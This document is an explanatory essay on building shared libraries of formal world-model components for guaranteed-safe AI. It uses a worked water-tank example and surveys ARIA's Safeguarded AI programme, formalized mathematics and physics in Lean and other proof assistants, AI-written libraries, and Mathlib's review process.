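# Building Shared Libraries of Formal World-Model Components

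## World models, safety guarantees and the idea of a shared library

A formal world model is a mathematical description of part of the world, which may be as small as a water tank or as large as a power grid, in a language whose statements and proofs a computer can check. Engineers already write such models for aircraft and car controllers, whose surroundings they know fairly well. In the last few years, some AI safety researchers have proposed using them more broadly, to determine what a powerful AI system may do. Before the system acts, a computer would check a proof that the action stays within agreed limits in the world as the model describes it.

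Safety guarantees based on world models need models of machinery, disease, traffic, markets and people. No single project can write them all well, which is the reason for proposing a shared library of components. A component is a self-contained part of a world model, published with its interface, assumptions, evidence and version so that others can reuse it. Programmers, mathematicians, biologists and nuclear engineers already keep similar libraries, and their experience is the best guide to whether one for world models could work.

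### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the scheme its name and its usual form, which has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification, also mathematical, describes which effects people will accept. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Ideally, the certificate is a formal proof. When a proof cannot be obtained, the verifier may give an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation.

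The argument for this effort is that testers can find failures, but finding none tells them little about inputs they haven't tried. The paper's example is ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

An invented waterworks illustrates the parts. Its tank can hold up to 100 m³ of water, and the volume V changes at the rate dV/dt = inflow − demand. Customers draw between 0 and 5 m³/h. A pump fills the tank at 6 m³/h ± 5 percent, or between 5.7 and 6.3 m³/h. A controller switches the pump on when V falls to 45 m³ and off when V rises to 80 m³, and either switch may come up to half an hour late. The power can fail for up to 4 hours, which stops the pump. The operator wants V to stay between 20 and 90 m³ at all times.

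That last requirement is the safety specification. The tank, customers, pump and power supply make up the world model, and the controller is the system to be verified. Here the controller is only a pair of thresholds, but a neural network that runs the pump when electricity is cheap could replace it without any change to the model or the specification.

A proof that the controller passes applies only to the model of the tank. If the fire brigade opens a hydrant and draws 9 m³/h, the theorem still holds for the model, but the real tank runs dry. Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this gap in a simple case. If there is reason to believe that the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the controller is safe in the model for n steps, then the confidence that it will be safe in reality is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a year of hourly steps, n is 8,760. With ε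 at one in a million, this lower bound is about 99.1 percent; with ε at one in ten thousand, it is about 42 percent. These are lower bounds because many model errors do no harm. Further proofs about the same model would not raise them, but a better model would.

Something similar has already happened in practice. In *MAGS* (2026), AI agents formalize the rules of a domain, then write programs with proofs that the programs obey them. All 220 outputs passed the proof checker, but only 82 of the 100 programs for a computer terminal also passed an independent security test. The other 18 had valid proofs of a property that left out something the testers cared about. Every verified program for graphics chips and robots passed its outside test, but the formal rules in those two domains already contained the properties being tested, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

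Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model this way. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Second, if an AI system can reliably carry out dangerous plans, the world must permit accurate models. Third, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least writes them down. The third reply is the strongest. The second doesn't show that people could read an accurate model, since it might be buried in a neural network, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both readable and highly accurate. They propose using a nondeterministic model, which lists everything a person might do without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to cover the whole list. The tank model already treats customers this way, specifying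 that they draw between 0 and 5 m³/h without predicting when. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its priorities but warns that they remain hard to construct.

### Checking a proof and checking a model

Formalization means writing a definition, theorem or model in a language that a proof assistant can check. Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, are software for writing and checking formal definitions and proofs. A small program inside the assistant, called the kernel, checks every proof. Users must trust the kernel, but not anything else that helped to find the proof. The scheme can therefore use an untrusted AI system to search for proofs by any method, because the kernel will reject incorrect ones.

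Until recently, finding the proof took the most effort. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives two well-known examples. Proving the 9,300-line core of the seL4 operating system correct took about 27 person-years. CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, took six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof. AI has since reduced this effort, and *CSLib* (2026), which sets out plans for a shared Lean library of computer science, rates AI as already superhuman at formal proof in pure mathematics.

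A kernel can check a proof about the waterworks, but it cannot check whether the equations describe the real tank. Engineers therefore distinguish verification from validation. Verification is showing that a model, proof or program meets its stated specification. Validation is showing, by comparison with observations, that a model describes reality well enough for its use. For the waterworks, verification means proving from the equations that the controller keeps V between 20 and 90, and validation means sending someone to compare the level gauge with the flow meters. If the tank has a slow leak that the equations omit, the proof still holds, but the measurements will not match the model.

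ARIA makes the same allowance for software. The specification may be incomplete, the list of possible attacks may omit a real one, and assumptions about the machine the program runs on may fail once it is in use. So the agency pays a separate team to attack the software that other teams have verified. A model of a physical system also needs to be challenged, mostly by checking it against measurements.

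### From version control to a national programme

The idea of storing world models the way programmers store code goes back at least to December 2022, when David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) posted *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The post sketches a whole system for safe AI and splits the work into learning a model of the world, planning against that model, and acting. AI services would draft the models and people would mostly review them. A version-control system would store the models, much as programmers use one to keep every past version of their code and a record of who changed what.

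This one was to track edits to the pieces of a causal model, each piece's review status among different groups of people, where those people defer to one another, and where they agree to disagree. An ordinary code project has to settle an argument before a change goes in, but here two groups could hold rival accounts of, say, how customers behave in a drought, and anyone relying on either account would see that the dispute was open. A second system would store what people want, and davidad saw that its contents would need reworking whenever the underlying causal model changed.

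As evidence that people could review on this scale, davidad pointed to Google, where by his account at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines of code. This is good evidence that people can review that much, but weaker evidence that they can review models well, because a reviewer can run code and see it fail, whereas a wrong claim about an epidemic may go unnoticed for years.

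The post grew into a public programme at ARIA, which the British government set up to fund risky research. In early 2024 ARIA published the programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). Dalrymple, by then the programme's director, proposed a "gatekeeper", in which AI systems would help experts model the relevant part of the world and search for proofs about a second AI system, which could then act only within the limits proved. Teams of people would have to audit the models, because everything else would rely on them. The plan's three technical areas were building tools (including a distributed version-control system for world models), doing the machine learning, and trying the result on real problems such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

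The thesis already gave a reason for sharing models, which is that the problems being modelled affect one another. A lockdown changes the demand on the power grid, and a vaccine project changes the course of the epidemic that prompted the lockdown, so people who model these separately must at some point connect their models. Yet the plan did not provide for a common stock of models. Everyone would share the language and the storage, and work on tools would be public and open-source by default, but the teams applying the tools could keep their domain models and libraries proprietary.

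AI progressed faster than ARIA had planned for, and the agency abandoned the machine-learning area just before applications for the area's main award closed. In a November interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected many of the abilities the area was meant to develop to arrive soon by default. The £18m award would have gone to a single non-profit body, according to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple later became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it from the start, took over as director.

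The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* of May 2026, moved the £18m to the tooling area and made cybersecurity the first application. Besides the speed of AI, Ammann's reason was that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely in the time available, so the programme would work on making society more resilient instead. The tooling is to be based on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things compose, and is to store models, specifications and proofs in a database built for AI agents. Ammann says it is still undecided who will look after the result once the programme ends in late 2027. According to the overview page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59m in total, of which £22m backs eight cybersecurity projects.

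The change both helps and hurts a library of world models. The language and storage now get more money, and ARIA's *Funded projects* still describes the aim as a platform to maintain formal world models, with theory good enough to "soundly over approximate" many domains. But the agency dropped its planned second round of funding for applications to physical systems, and water and wastewater operations now appear only in Ammann's list of possible later domains. Cybersecurity needs models too, mainly of processors and attackers. ARIA notes that chip designers usually describe their instruction sets only in prose, in documents hundreds of pages long, whose ambiguities come to light when two chips behave differently. Formal versions would be well worth sharing. They are also easier to write than models of a town's water demand, because a manufacturer decides what a processor should do.

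### What a component must record

Someone who finds a tank model in a library needs more than an equation to judge, without asking its maker, whether it fits. Dalrymple defines a mathematical model by its state space (the possible conditions of the system) and its dynamics (the rule by which they change). Dalrymple and colleagues add that the model must represent how uncertain each piece is and where it applies. The domain of validity is the range of conditions in which somebody has shown that the component describes reality well enough. To be reusable, a component also needs an interface, a contract, evidence and a version. The interface consists of the quantities, with units and types, through which a component exchanges information with others. The contract states an assumption about the component's surroundings and what the component guarantees if the assumption holds.

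The record for the tank alone, without pump, controller or power supply, could read as follows.

| Entry | Content for the tank |
|---|---|
| State | V, the volume of water, in m³, from 0 to 100 |
| Interface | In: inflow q and demand d, both in m³/h. Out: V, in m³ |
| Dynamics | dV/dt = q − d |
| Uncertainty | q and d may take any value in their ranges and change at any moment; no probabilities |
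| Contract | Assumes q between 0 and 6.3 and d between 0 and 5. Guarantees that over any h hours V falls by at most 5h and rises by at most 6.3h |
| Domain of validity | V strictly between 0 and 100; no leak, no overflow |
| Evidence | Survey of the tank's dimensions; logged levels compared with metered flows |
| Version | 1.0, with date, reviewers and any open disagreement |

Without stated units, a pump model that reports liters per second would connect to this tank without an error. The domain of validity matters because the equation is false for a full tank, which spills, and for an empty one, from which customers cannot draw water. The contract shows what a change to the waterworks affects. If the operator installs a pump that delivers 8 m³/h, the tank's equation still holds but the assumption on q does not, so every conclusion that relied on the guarantee needs checking again.

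The entry for uncertainty can describe a best estimate or an over-approximation, and the choice determines what the component can be used for. If the pump runs for 4 hours while nobody draws water, the best estimate is that the tank gains 24 m³, while an over-approximation says that it gains between 22.8 and 25.2 m³. The best estimate suits someone planning next month's electricity bill. A safety proof needs the over-approximation, which allows every behavior the real system can show, and possibly more, so that a proof about the model also covers the system. A theorem about a pump that delivers exactly 6 m³/h does not apply to a real pump that delivers 5.8 m³/h.

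Dalrymple and colleagues call the precise version of this condition sound abstraction. Leaving probabilities aside, each real state has one or more descriptions in the model. Whenever the real system can move from one state to another, the model must be able to reach every description of the new state from at least one description of the old state. The model must therefore cover every move the real system can make, though it may also allow moves that never happen.

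Extra moves can make a safety proof impossible, though. Suppose a cautious modeler raises the limit on demand from 5 to 6 m³/h. The pump is only guaranteed to deliver 5.7 m³/h, so in the model the customers can drain the tank whatever the controller does, and no controller can be proved safe. But if the range is too narrow, the proof doesn't apply to the real waterworks.

Even "plus or minus 5 percent" is ambiguous. It may mean that the pump never strays outside the range, or that it does so on one day in twenty. Dalrymple's thesis calls for a language that can express both Knightian uncertainty, which gives only a range of possibilities, and Bayesian uncertainty, which assigns them probabilities. If a record doesn't specify which kind it uses, a user may mistake a likely range for a guaranteed one and base a proof on it.

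Once other people rely on a component, it has dependents, which are the projects, proofs and systems that use it directly or through other components. Dependents create work that a private model never needs. Curation means checking, annotating and correcting contributed models before and after publication. Proof repair means restoring proofs that stopped checking after someone changed a thing they depend on. Users will also want to join components, either by coupling or by composition. Coupling is running separately built simulation models together while they exchange data. Composition is combining components by a defined operation so that properties of the whole can be derived from properties of the parts, which a proof about the whole waterworks would require. If the result will control something dangerous, it must also go through qualification, the process by which a component or tool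 is accepted, by a regulator or under a standard, for a stated safety-critical use.

### Sharing models or building them for the purpose

The first argument for a library is cost. Dalrymple and colleagues expect much of the expense of guaranteed safety to be spread over time, because once good specifications and verification methods exist, checking each new AI system against them should be cheap, whereas thorough testing has to start over for each system. Their point is about specifications and methods, but it partly applies to world models too, since one tank model can serve any number of controllers. Another town can reuse the model's equation, contract and proofs, but it has to survey its own tank.

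As proofs become easier to produce, the argument that shared models get better scrutiny becomes stronger. Ammann observes that as machines take over proof search, trust comes to rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to read those. Careful reading is scarce. Forty waterworks that each write their own pump model might give each model one hurried review. By sharing a model, they could use the same total effort to review it much more thoroughly, and test it against operating data from all forty. This depends on users actually reviewing the model rather than each assuming that someone else has.

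Sharing also makes results comparable. Two firms may each offer a controller with a proof of safety, one assuming that customers never draw more than 3 m³/h and the other allowing them to draw up to 5. A buyer who sees only the word "proved" cannot tell that the second proof covers a wider range of demand. With a common model, either both proofs use the same limit or the buyer can see that the limits differ. A regulator can also challenge an assumption once instead of looking for it in every application. *CSLib* is based on a similar hope for software, that developers will build secure systems from components that others have already verified.

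On the other hand, the right amount of detail depends on the question. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be complete, and that what is adequate depends on the specification and the context of use. A coarser model is easier to verify but predicts less accurately. For a water tank, questions about overflow require only the volume of water, questions about chlorine require knowing how the water mixes and how long it has stood, and questions about burst pipes require pressure. A single model that covered all three questions would be slow to verify and awkward to read, and it would include detail most users never need. The library can instead hold several models of the same tank, but then somebody has to prove how they relate, which isn't necessary in a project that writes one model for one question.

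Some researchers would go further and have each AI system build its own world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act while building a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can use. Such a model would fit the agent's surroundings closely and adapt when they change, whereas a published model stays the same until someone issues a new version. The proposal is a research vision with partial results. It also gives up the main advantage of a library, which is that outsiders can read a model before an agent relies on it.

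The last argument for separate models is that a mistake in one does not spread to the others. Engineers multiply the failure rates of independent safeguards, so two that each fail once in a thousand times should fail together once in a million. Two safeguards that import the same faulty pump model are not independent. Their shared fault is a common-cause error, one error that makes many systems wrong at once because they share the faulty part, and a popular library can easily spread such an error. Separate models protect against this only to the extent that their makers' mistakes are independent. If forty teams copy the same wrong figure from a manufacturer's data sheet, their models also have a common-cause error, and there is no list of dependents showing whom to warn.

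## Building on the mathematics and physics already formalized

The tank's equation, dV/dt = q − d, contains a derivative, and proofs about it use limits, integrals and the real numbers, all of which a modeler can import. Lean's main library of formalized mathematics, Mathlib, held 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems from 772 contributors in September 2026, according to *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026). Isabelle's users publish in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a refereed collection of separate developments. Rocq's formalized analysis is spread across several packages, such as Coquelicot for calculus, MathComp-Analysis for measure theory and Flocq for computer arithmetic. A modeler cannot simply import a proof from one proof assistant into another, so the choice of assistant largely determines which existing results the modeler can reuse.

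### The level of the tank

Modelers usually begin by proving that an equation has exactly one solution. Without that proof, a theorem about "the" water level might apply to no solution, or to only one of several. The standard tool is the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which is in both Mathlib and the Archive. It covers equations of the form dV/dt = f(t, V) when f is continuous in time and Lipschitz in V, meaning that a change in V alters f by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

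The tank as it stands doesn't need the theorem, because q and d do not depend on V. The level is V(0) plus the integral of q − d up to the present, and Mathlib's integral exists for any bounded, measurable flows. This formula still works when the pump starts, even though the inflow jumps and V has no derivative at that instant.

If the tank had a hole in the bottom, water would drain at a rate proportional to √V, assuming straight sides. The slope of √V grows without bound as V approaches zero, so the Lipschitz condition fails for an empty tank, though it holds above any positive level. A component valid from 20 m³ upward can therefore import the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, but one that also covers the empty tank needs a different argument.

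A comparison lemma then supplies the bounds in the tank's contract. Since q − d is at least −5, its integral over h hours is at least −5h, by Mathlib's lemma that integration preserves inequalities. For the leaking tank, the rate depends on the level. By Grönwall's inequality, also in Mathlib, two solutions starting a distance δ apart are at most δe^(Kt) apart after time t, where K is the Lipschitz constant. If K is 0.01 per hour and the gauge misreads the starting level by 1 m³, a 24-hour forecast is off by at most about 1.27 m³. This bound is safe but loose, because the fuller tank leaks faster and so the gap would shrink.

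Switching takes more work. Suppose the level falls to 45 m³, the pump starts half an hour late, and the power then fails for 4 hours. Customers can draw 22.5 m³ in those 4.5 hours, which leaves 22.5 m³. A pump that stops half an hour late overshoots 80 m³ by at most 3.15 m³. Both results meet the specification, but a theorem about all future times also needs an induction over the switches and a proof that infinitely many switches cannot occur in a finite time. The second follows because the pump needs at least five and a half hours to raise the level from 45 to 80 m³, and customers need longer than that to lower it again.

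The induction fails because the description of the waterworks lacks an assumption. The description limits a power cut to 4 hours but does not limit how soon the next one may follow. A second cut straight after the first would start with 22.5 m³ in the tank and take it below 20 m³ after half an hour. When demand is high, the running pump may raise the volume by as little as 0.7 m³/h, so recovering the 20 m³ lost in one cut can take nearly 29 hours. The theorem is true if the power also stays on for at least 29 hours between cuts.

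Mathlib supplies the induction and the integrals, but a modeler working in Lean still has to write the switching rule and complete the proof. KeYmaera X, a prover from Carnegie Mellon University, is designed for such hybrid systems, in which a controller switches while physical quantities vary continuously. Its user writes a small program that mixes commands, such as starting a pump, with differential equations, then proves invariants, which are statements that stay true while the program runs. During a power cut, for example, V plus 5 times the hours elapsed never decreases, because its rate of change, 5 − d, is never negative. This shows, without solving the equation, that a 4-hour cut lowers V by at most 20 m³.

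Users of KeYmaera X trust the axioms of its logic, which are in a kernel of roughly 1,700 lines, and the external programs it uses for real arithmetic. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs contains a machine-checked proof that the logic is sound. Users also supply the differential equation as an assumption.

### Random demand

So far customers may draw any amount between 0 and 5 m³/h. A modeler with years of meter readings may prefer probabilities. A Markov kernel can express them by assigning to each present state a probability distribution over the next state, such as next hour's demand given this hour's. Mathlib has kernels, rules for composing them, and the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which joins a sequence of kernels into one distribution over whole histories. It also has conditional expectation, martingales (processes whose expected future value equals their present value), and Doob's inequalities,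 which bound the chance that a process ever crosses a limit. Isabelle has martingales in discrete and continuous time.

Modeling noise that varies continuously in time requires Brownian motion, which no proof assistant had until late 2025, when Degenne, Ledvinka, Marion and Pfaffelhuber constructed it in a Lean package built on Mathlib. In June 2026, Coelho's *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* formalized the Itô integral, which adds up the effect of such noise over time, and Itô's formula, the chain rule for noisy quantities. This version of the formula required bounded derivatives, so it did not apply even to x². Coelho had removed that restriction by November, and *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) proves the formula for every twice continuously differentiable function. It also shows that stochastic differential equations with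 Lipschitz coefficients have unique solutions over any length of time.

The library now has about 158,000 lines and lists 804 results. Coelho marks 766 of them as proved in full and 18 as restatements of results from other libraries, and acknowledges that the remaining 20 prove less than their names suggest. The properties of jump processes, which a modeler would want for pipe bursts, are mostly assumed rather than proved.

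Coelho's theorem applies directly to a noisy tank, with a term σ dB added to its equation. But Brownian noise is unbounded, so the modeled level leaves the band from 20 to 90 m³ with positive probability under any controller, and "always" in the specification has to become "except with probability at most p".

Coelho's treatment of financial contracts also suggests how to keep specifications separate from world models. The library describes a contract's payments without referring to any market model, and Coelho values the same contract in the Black–Scholes model, a binomial tree and several others. Similarly, a rule about water levels could stay fixed while modelers replace one model of demand with another.

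### Water that moves

Whether the chlorine lasts depends on where in the tank the water is, so the unknown is a function of position as well as time, and its equation is a partial differential equation (PDE). Formalized PDE theory is recent. In April 2026, Armstrong and Kempe proved in *Formalization of De Giorgi–Nash–Moser Theory in Lean* that solutions of a broad class of steady-state equations are continuous even when the material they describe varies abruptly from place to place. By their account, it was the first Lean proof of a substantial theorem about the solutions of a PDE. In September 2026, Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens proved in *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4* conditions under which such equations have solutions in a bounded region that are zero on its edge, and conditions under which those solutions are smooth inside it.

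They have not yet proved that solutions are smooth up to the boundary. A full treatment requires integration by parts with a boundary term, which Mathlib lacks. This is a serious gap for engineers, because inlets, outlets and walls are all on the boundary.

The two projects also show that a proved theorem may leave little for others to build on. Both need Sobolev spaces, whose functions need only have derivatives in an averaged sense. Mathlib defines them on all of space using the Fourier transform, which does not suit a tank with walls. Armstrong and Kempe therefore built their own version for bounded regions, and Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens independently built another a few months later. Lemmas about one version can't be applied to the other until someone proves that the two agree.

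Work on random processes has built on earlier formalizations more successfully. *Weak uniqueness for the stochastic heat equation with nondegenerate diffusion* (2026) treats heat flow with random disturbances. Its Lean proofs import Mathlib, the Brownian motion package and Coelho's library. Its own tools, including stochastic integrals for noise spread over space, are modules that others can import for different models. These four layers of work by different people are compatible because each author used the definitions of the layer below.

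### Error bounds for computed answers

When a modeler cannot solve an equation and simulates it instead, a proof must cover the simulation's errors. Even a simulation of the tank has errors. If a program updates the level every hour and rounds to the nearest liter, each step introduces an error of at most 0.0005 m³, but over the 8,760 hours of a year these errors can total as much as 4.4 m³ unless the program resets the level from the gauge.

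*Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He et al., 2026) singles out numerical analysis as an area that Mathlib does not support well. The older proof assistants Isabelle and Rocq are ahead here. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs contains Fabian Immler's verified solver for ordinary differential equations, which computes regions that provably contain the true solution. Immler used it to check the numerical part of a proof about the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection with chaotic solutions. In Rocq, the Flocq library formalizes floating-point arithmetic, and Sylvie Boldo and colleagues used it to prove a C program for the one-dimensional wave equation correct. Their bound covers both the error from replacing the equation with small steps and the rounding error.

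For random simulation, Krippendorf and colleagues point to an Isabelle proof that Monte Carlo estimates converge under stated assumptions. Such a result limits the chance of a large error, but any single estimate remains uncertain. They also describe a method that bounds how far a neural network's output departs from satisfying a differential equation. Showing that the output is close to the true solution takes a further argument about the equation and its starting or boundary conditions.

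### Physical laws as assumptions

Lean's physics library began as HepLean, which covered high-energy physics. It then became PhysLean, and is now called Physlib after merging with a quantum information library. It covers some electromagnetism, quantum field theory and string theory. A separate layer, PhyslibAlpha, accepts contributions after a lighter review. *Physics as Code* (2026), a paper on a family of particle-physics models, shows how contributors intend the library to work, with later authors able to import the definitions without restating the conventions.

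In Physlib, an author may begin with whatever equation suits the problem and prove what follows from it, instead of starting from one set of axioms for all of physics. Krippendorf and colleagues give a deliberately small example in which a particle consists of a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive. From these they prove that kinetic energy is never negative, and anyone who applies the theorem to a particle must first show that its mass is positive.

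Lean also has a command, `axiom`, that declares a statement true without proof. Physicists could use it for laws of nature, but Krippendorf and colleagues advise against this. Suppose one contributor declared as an axiom that tanks lose water only through their outlets, and another that some tank leaks. These axioms contradict each other, and Lean can prove anything from a contradiction, including that every controller is safe. If each contributor instead states the assumption as a hypothesis of the theorems that need it, one library can contain both models and remain consistent.

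Formalized chemical physics takes physical assumptions as hypotheses. Bobbin and colleagues, for example, derived Langmuir's formula for how much gas sticks to a surface from three premises: molecules land at a rate proportional to the pressure and the number of free sites, they leave at a rate proportional to the number of occupied sites, and the two rates balance. Lean checked the algebra between the premises and the formula, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given surface satisfies the premises.

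Krippendorf and colleagues also report that Douglas and colleagues constructed a simple quantum field and proved that it satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms. These axioms are conditions that a field theory ought to meet, and Douglas and colleagues proved them for their field rather than assuming them.

*Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory* (Zhang and Pong, 2026) formalizes a low-pass filter, which uses a resistor and a capacitor to let slow signals through and block fast ones. Zhang and Pong define each component by its law, connect the two, and derive that the output is 1/(1 + jωRC) times the input, where ω is the signal's frequency, R the resistance, C the capacitance and j the imaginary unit. They treat "open circuit" as a separate case because the textbook formula for the capacitor's impedance, 1/(jωC), divides by zero for a steady voltage. Lean sets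 1/0 to 0, so using this formula as the definition would have turned a capacitor that blocks steady current into a plain wire.

They also list Kirchhoff's two laws among their theorems, but the proofs only restate conditions already written into the definition of the circuit, so the theorems are not evidence for the laws. They do not derive capacitance from electromagnetism either. Pong helps maintain Physlib, but the two did not build on it, partly because its electromagnetic theory is not developed enough.

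The filter theorem is still useful for safety because it holds for all non-negative values of R and C. A modeler who knows only that a resistor is within 5 percent of its labeled value can apply the theorem to every value in that range and get an over-approximation of the filter's behavior. The theorem does not cover a resistor whose value drifts while the signal passes, or a load on the output. Zhang and Pong leave it to engineering judgment whether the model matches the hardware, since no proof assistant can check that the component laws hold for a physical circuit.

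But a proof can show where a law must fail. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof, with a Lean formalization, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. Real water never reaches infinite speed, so the equations must stop describing it before then. The theorem also rules out any fluid component in a library that guarantees smooth flow under every force.

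Every component needs physical units. *Lean4Physics* (2025) introduces a separate Lean library, also called PhysLib, with seven base units (time, length, mass, electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity) and rules for calculating and differentiating with quantities that carry them. Isabelle's Archive has a type system for physical quantities that rejects adding a volume to a flow before anyone attempts a proof.

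An interface must fix the unit as well as the dimension. Liters per second and cubic meters per hour are both volume per time, so dimension checking alone would not protect the waterworks from confusing them, although the same number means 3.6 times as much flow in liters per second. The library also needs proved conversions between units. Krippendorf and colleagues include dimension checking among the tools that several physics projects need and that could become projects in their own right.

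### What AI has added

AI has sped up formalization. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean, about five times the size of Mathlib.

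The most relevant effort for modelers is Atlas, a library that Rammal, Patel and colleagues released in May 2026 and describe in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*. Thousands of AI agents, most of them running Claude Opus 4.6, spent about a week on each of 26 open-access textbooks, with hardly any human help. They produced over 45,000 declarations in about 500,000 lines of Lean and formalized 2,855 of the 4,007 statements the team had targeted. The table below shows the results for the books closest to a modeler's needs, and its last column gives the lines of Lean per formalized statement.

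| Textbook | Statements formalized | Lines of Lean | Lines per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real analysis | 175 of 177 | 2,224 | 13 |
| Functional analysis | 68 of 72 | 2,006 | 30 |
| Probability | 84 of 100 | 8,231 | 98 |
| Partial differential equations | 86 of 105 | 20,740 | 241 |
| High-dimensional statistics | 65 of 73 | 31,715 | 488 |

The last column is a rough guide to what Mathlib already had. Mathlib covers real analysis well, so the agents often needed only a few lines to connect a textbook statement to it, but for PDEs they had to build much of the groundwork themselves.

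Atlas is harder to import from than its size suggests. Rammal and colleagues formalized each book separately, without planning for the books to fit one another or Mathlib, and none of the 26 is complete. They also count a statement as formalized if its own proof is sound, even when that proof relies on another target statement that the agents failed to prove. A modeler who uses an Atlas theorem in a safety proof therefore has to check everything the theorem depends on, which Lean can do automatically by listing its unproved assumptions. Coelho runs such a check on every library result that the finance catalog cites, because the Brownian motion package contains unfinished proofs, and found that none of the cited results depends on one.

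A theorem is finished once the kernel accepts its proof, but a library also needs supporting lemmas, a single version of each concept, and definitions general enough for uses its authors did not foresee. An audit of Coelho's finance library removed about sixty parallel developments, including five definitions of the same kind of sum. Krippendorf and colleagues find current AI much weaker at organizing a library this way than at writing proofs, because it requires a view of the whole project.

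People can direct AI to build reusable libraries of formal mathematics. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) distinguishes quick AI formalization, which checks that a theorem is true, from work in which a person guides the definitions and statements. When Taylor told his colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz that AI could now write Lean, Muñoz-Lahoz set out to build a reusable library for their specialty, Banach lattices, and had its core theory in place within two months. A library for the mathematics of a waterworks would need someone who knows that subject equally well to choose the definitions.

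## Reviewing contributions: Mathlib and the libraries written by AI

Someone has to decide what goes into a shared library. Mathlib's reviewers often discuss a contribution for weeks, even though the kernel has already checked that its proofs are valid. Much of the 2026 debate over AI-written mathematics is about whether AI systems can take over this reviewing.

### One contribution to Mathlib

A contribution starts as a pull request, a proposed change that others can read, test and discuss before it enters the library. On May 13, the review queue published by Mathlib (2026) included pull request 28685 by Mitchell Horner. It proved a version of the Erdős–Stone theorem, roughly that a network must contain a certain densely linked pattern if each of its points has enough connections. The request added 323 lines and relied on seven earlier requests that had already been accepted into the library.

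Mathlib's servers first check each contribution automatically. They rebuild the library with the new code and reject it if a proof is unfinished or uses an extra axiom. They also run linters, programs that look for bad habits in otherwise valid code. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) counts 53 of them. Many enforce a common style, so reviewers don't have to argue about spacing. Others catch likely mistakes. One flags subtraction of natural numbers, because Lean makes 3 − 5 equal 0 there. A model that stored a tank's volume as a natural number of liters would therefore never show a shortage. Another reports assumptions that a proof doesn't use, which often means the theorem is more general than its author thought.

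A script then labels the request by subject, in this case combinatorics, and an experimental script suggests reviewers from a file of each person's expertise. Anyone may comment, and three people besides Horner had. One of Mathlib's appointed reviewers had endorsed the request with the comment "maintainer merge", which notifies the maintainers, the small group who can accept changes. Baanen and colleagues compare reviewers to a journal's referees and maintainers to its editors. Once a maintainer approves, a program called bors tests the change against the current library and merges it only if everything still compiles. On May 13, Horner's request had spent 69 days in review and was still waiting for a maintainer.

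In 2025 Mathlib had 1.9 million lines of code and about 1,500 open pull requests. Reviewers had endorsed 1,659 of 4,986 merged pull requests, about one in three, before a maintainer accepted them (Rothgang, 2025, *Scaling mathlib*). By August 2026 Mathlib had 28 maintainers, the same number as in early 2025, and 32 other reviewers (Rothgang, 2026, *Introduction to Mathlib*). Over roughly the same time the library grew by about a quarter, to 2.36 million lines (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026, *Lean Census*).

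In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman observes that the number of open pull requests was still growing in 2026, partly because of AI coding tools. In December 2025, contributors used Lean Zulip, the community's chat site, to draft a rule on disclosing AI use, and Mathlib labels requests that contain AI-written code. One of these in the May queue, on polygons, had been in review for 78 days, although its author had edited everything Claude Code wrote. *MathlibPR* is a benchmark built from Mathlib's past requests to test whether language models can tell which ones are ready to merge.

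A modeler may have to wait in the same queue. In May the queue contained a 200-line request on the exponential distribution, which engineers often use to describe the time between power cuts. The request included the distribution's "memoryless" property, which means that the chance of an event in the next hour doesn't depend on how long one has already waited.

### Why people review code that already checks

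Baanen and colleagues explain that a proof without gaps is correct, but a concept usually has several possible definitions, some much easier to build on than others. Choosing among them requires someone who knows how people will use the concept. Review also passes that knowledge on to newcomers, who can propose changes without fear of breaking anyone's proofs.

Reviewers also ask for generality. A lemma about a 100 m³ tank doesn't help a town whose tank holds 60 m³, but a lemma for any capacity covers both and is usually no harder to prove. Reviewers then check whether the new material fits what is already in the library. Without this check, projects can end up with separate versions of the same concept, as the two PDE projects did with Sobolev spaces.

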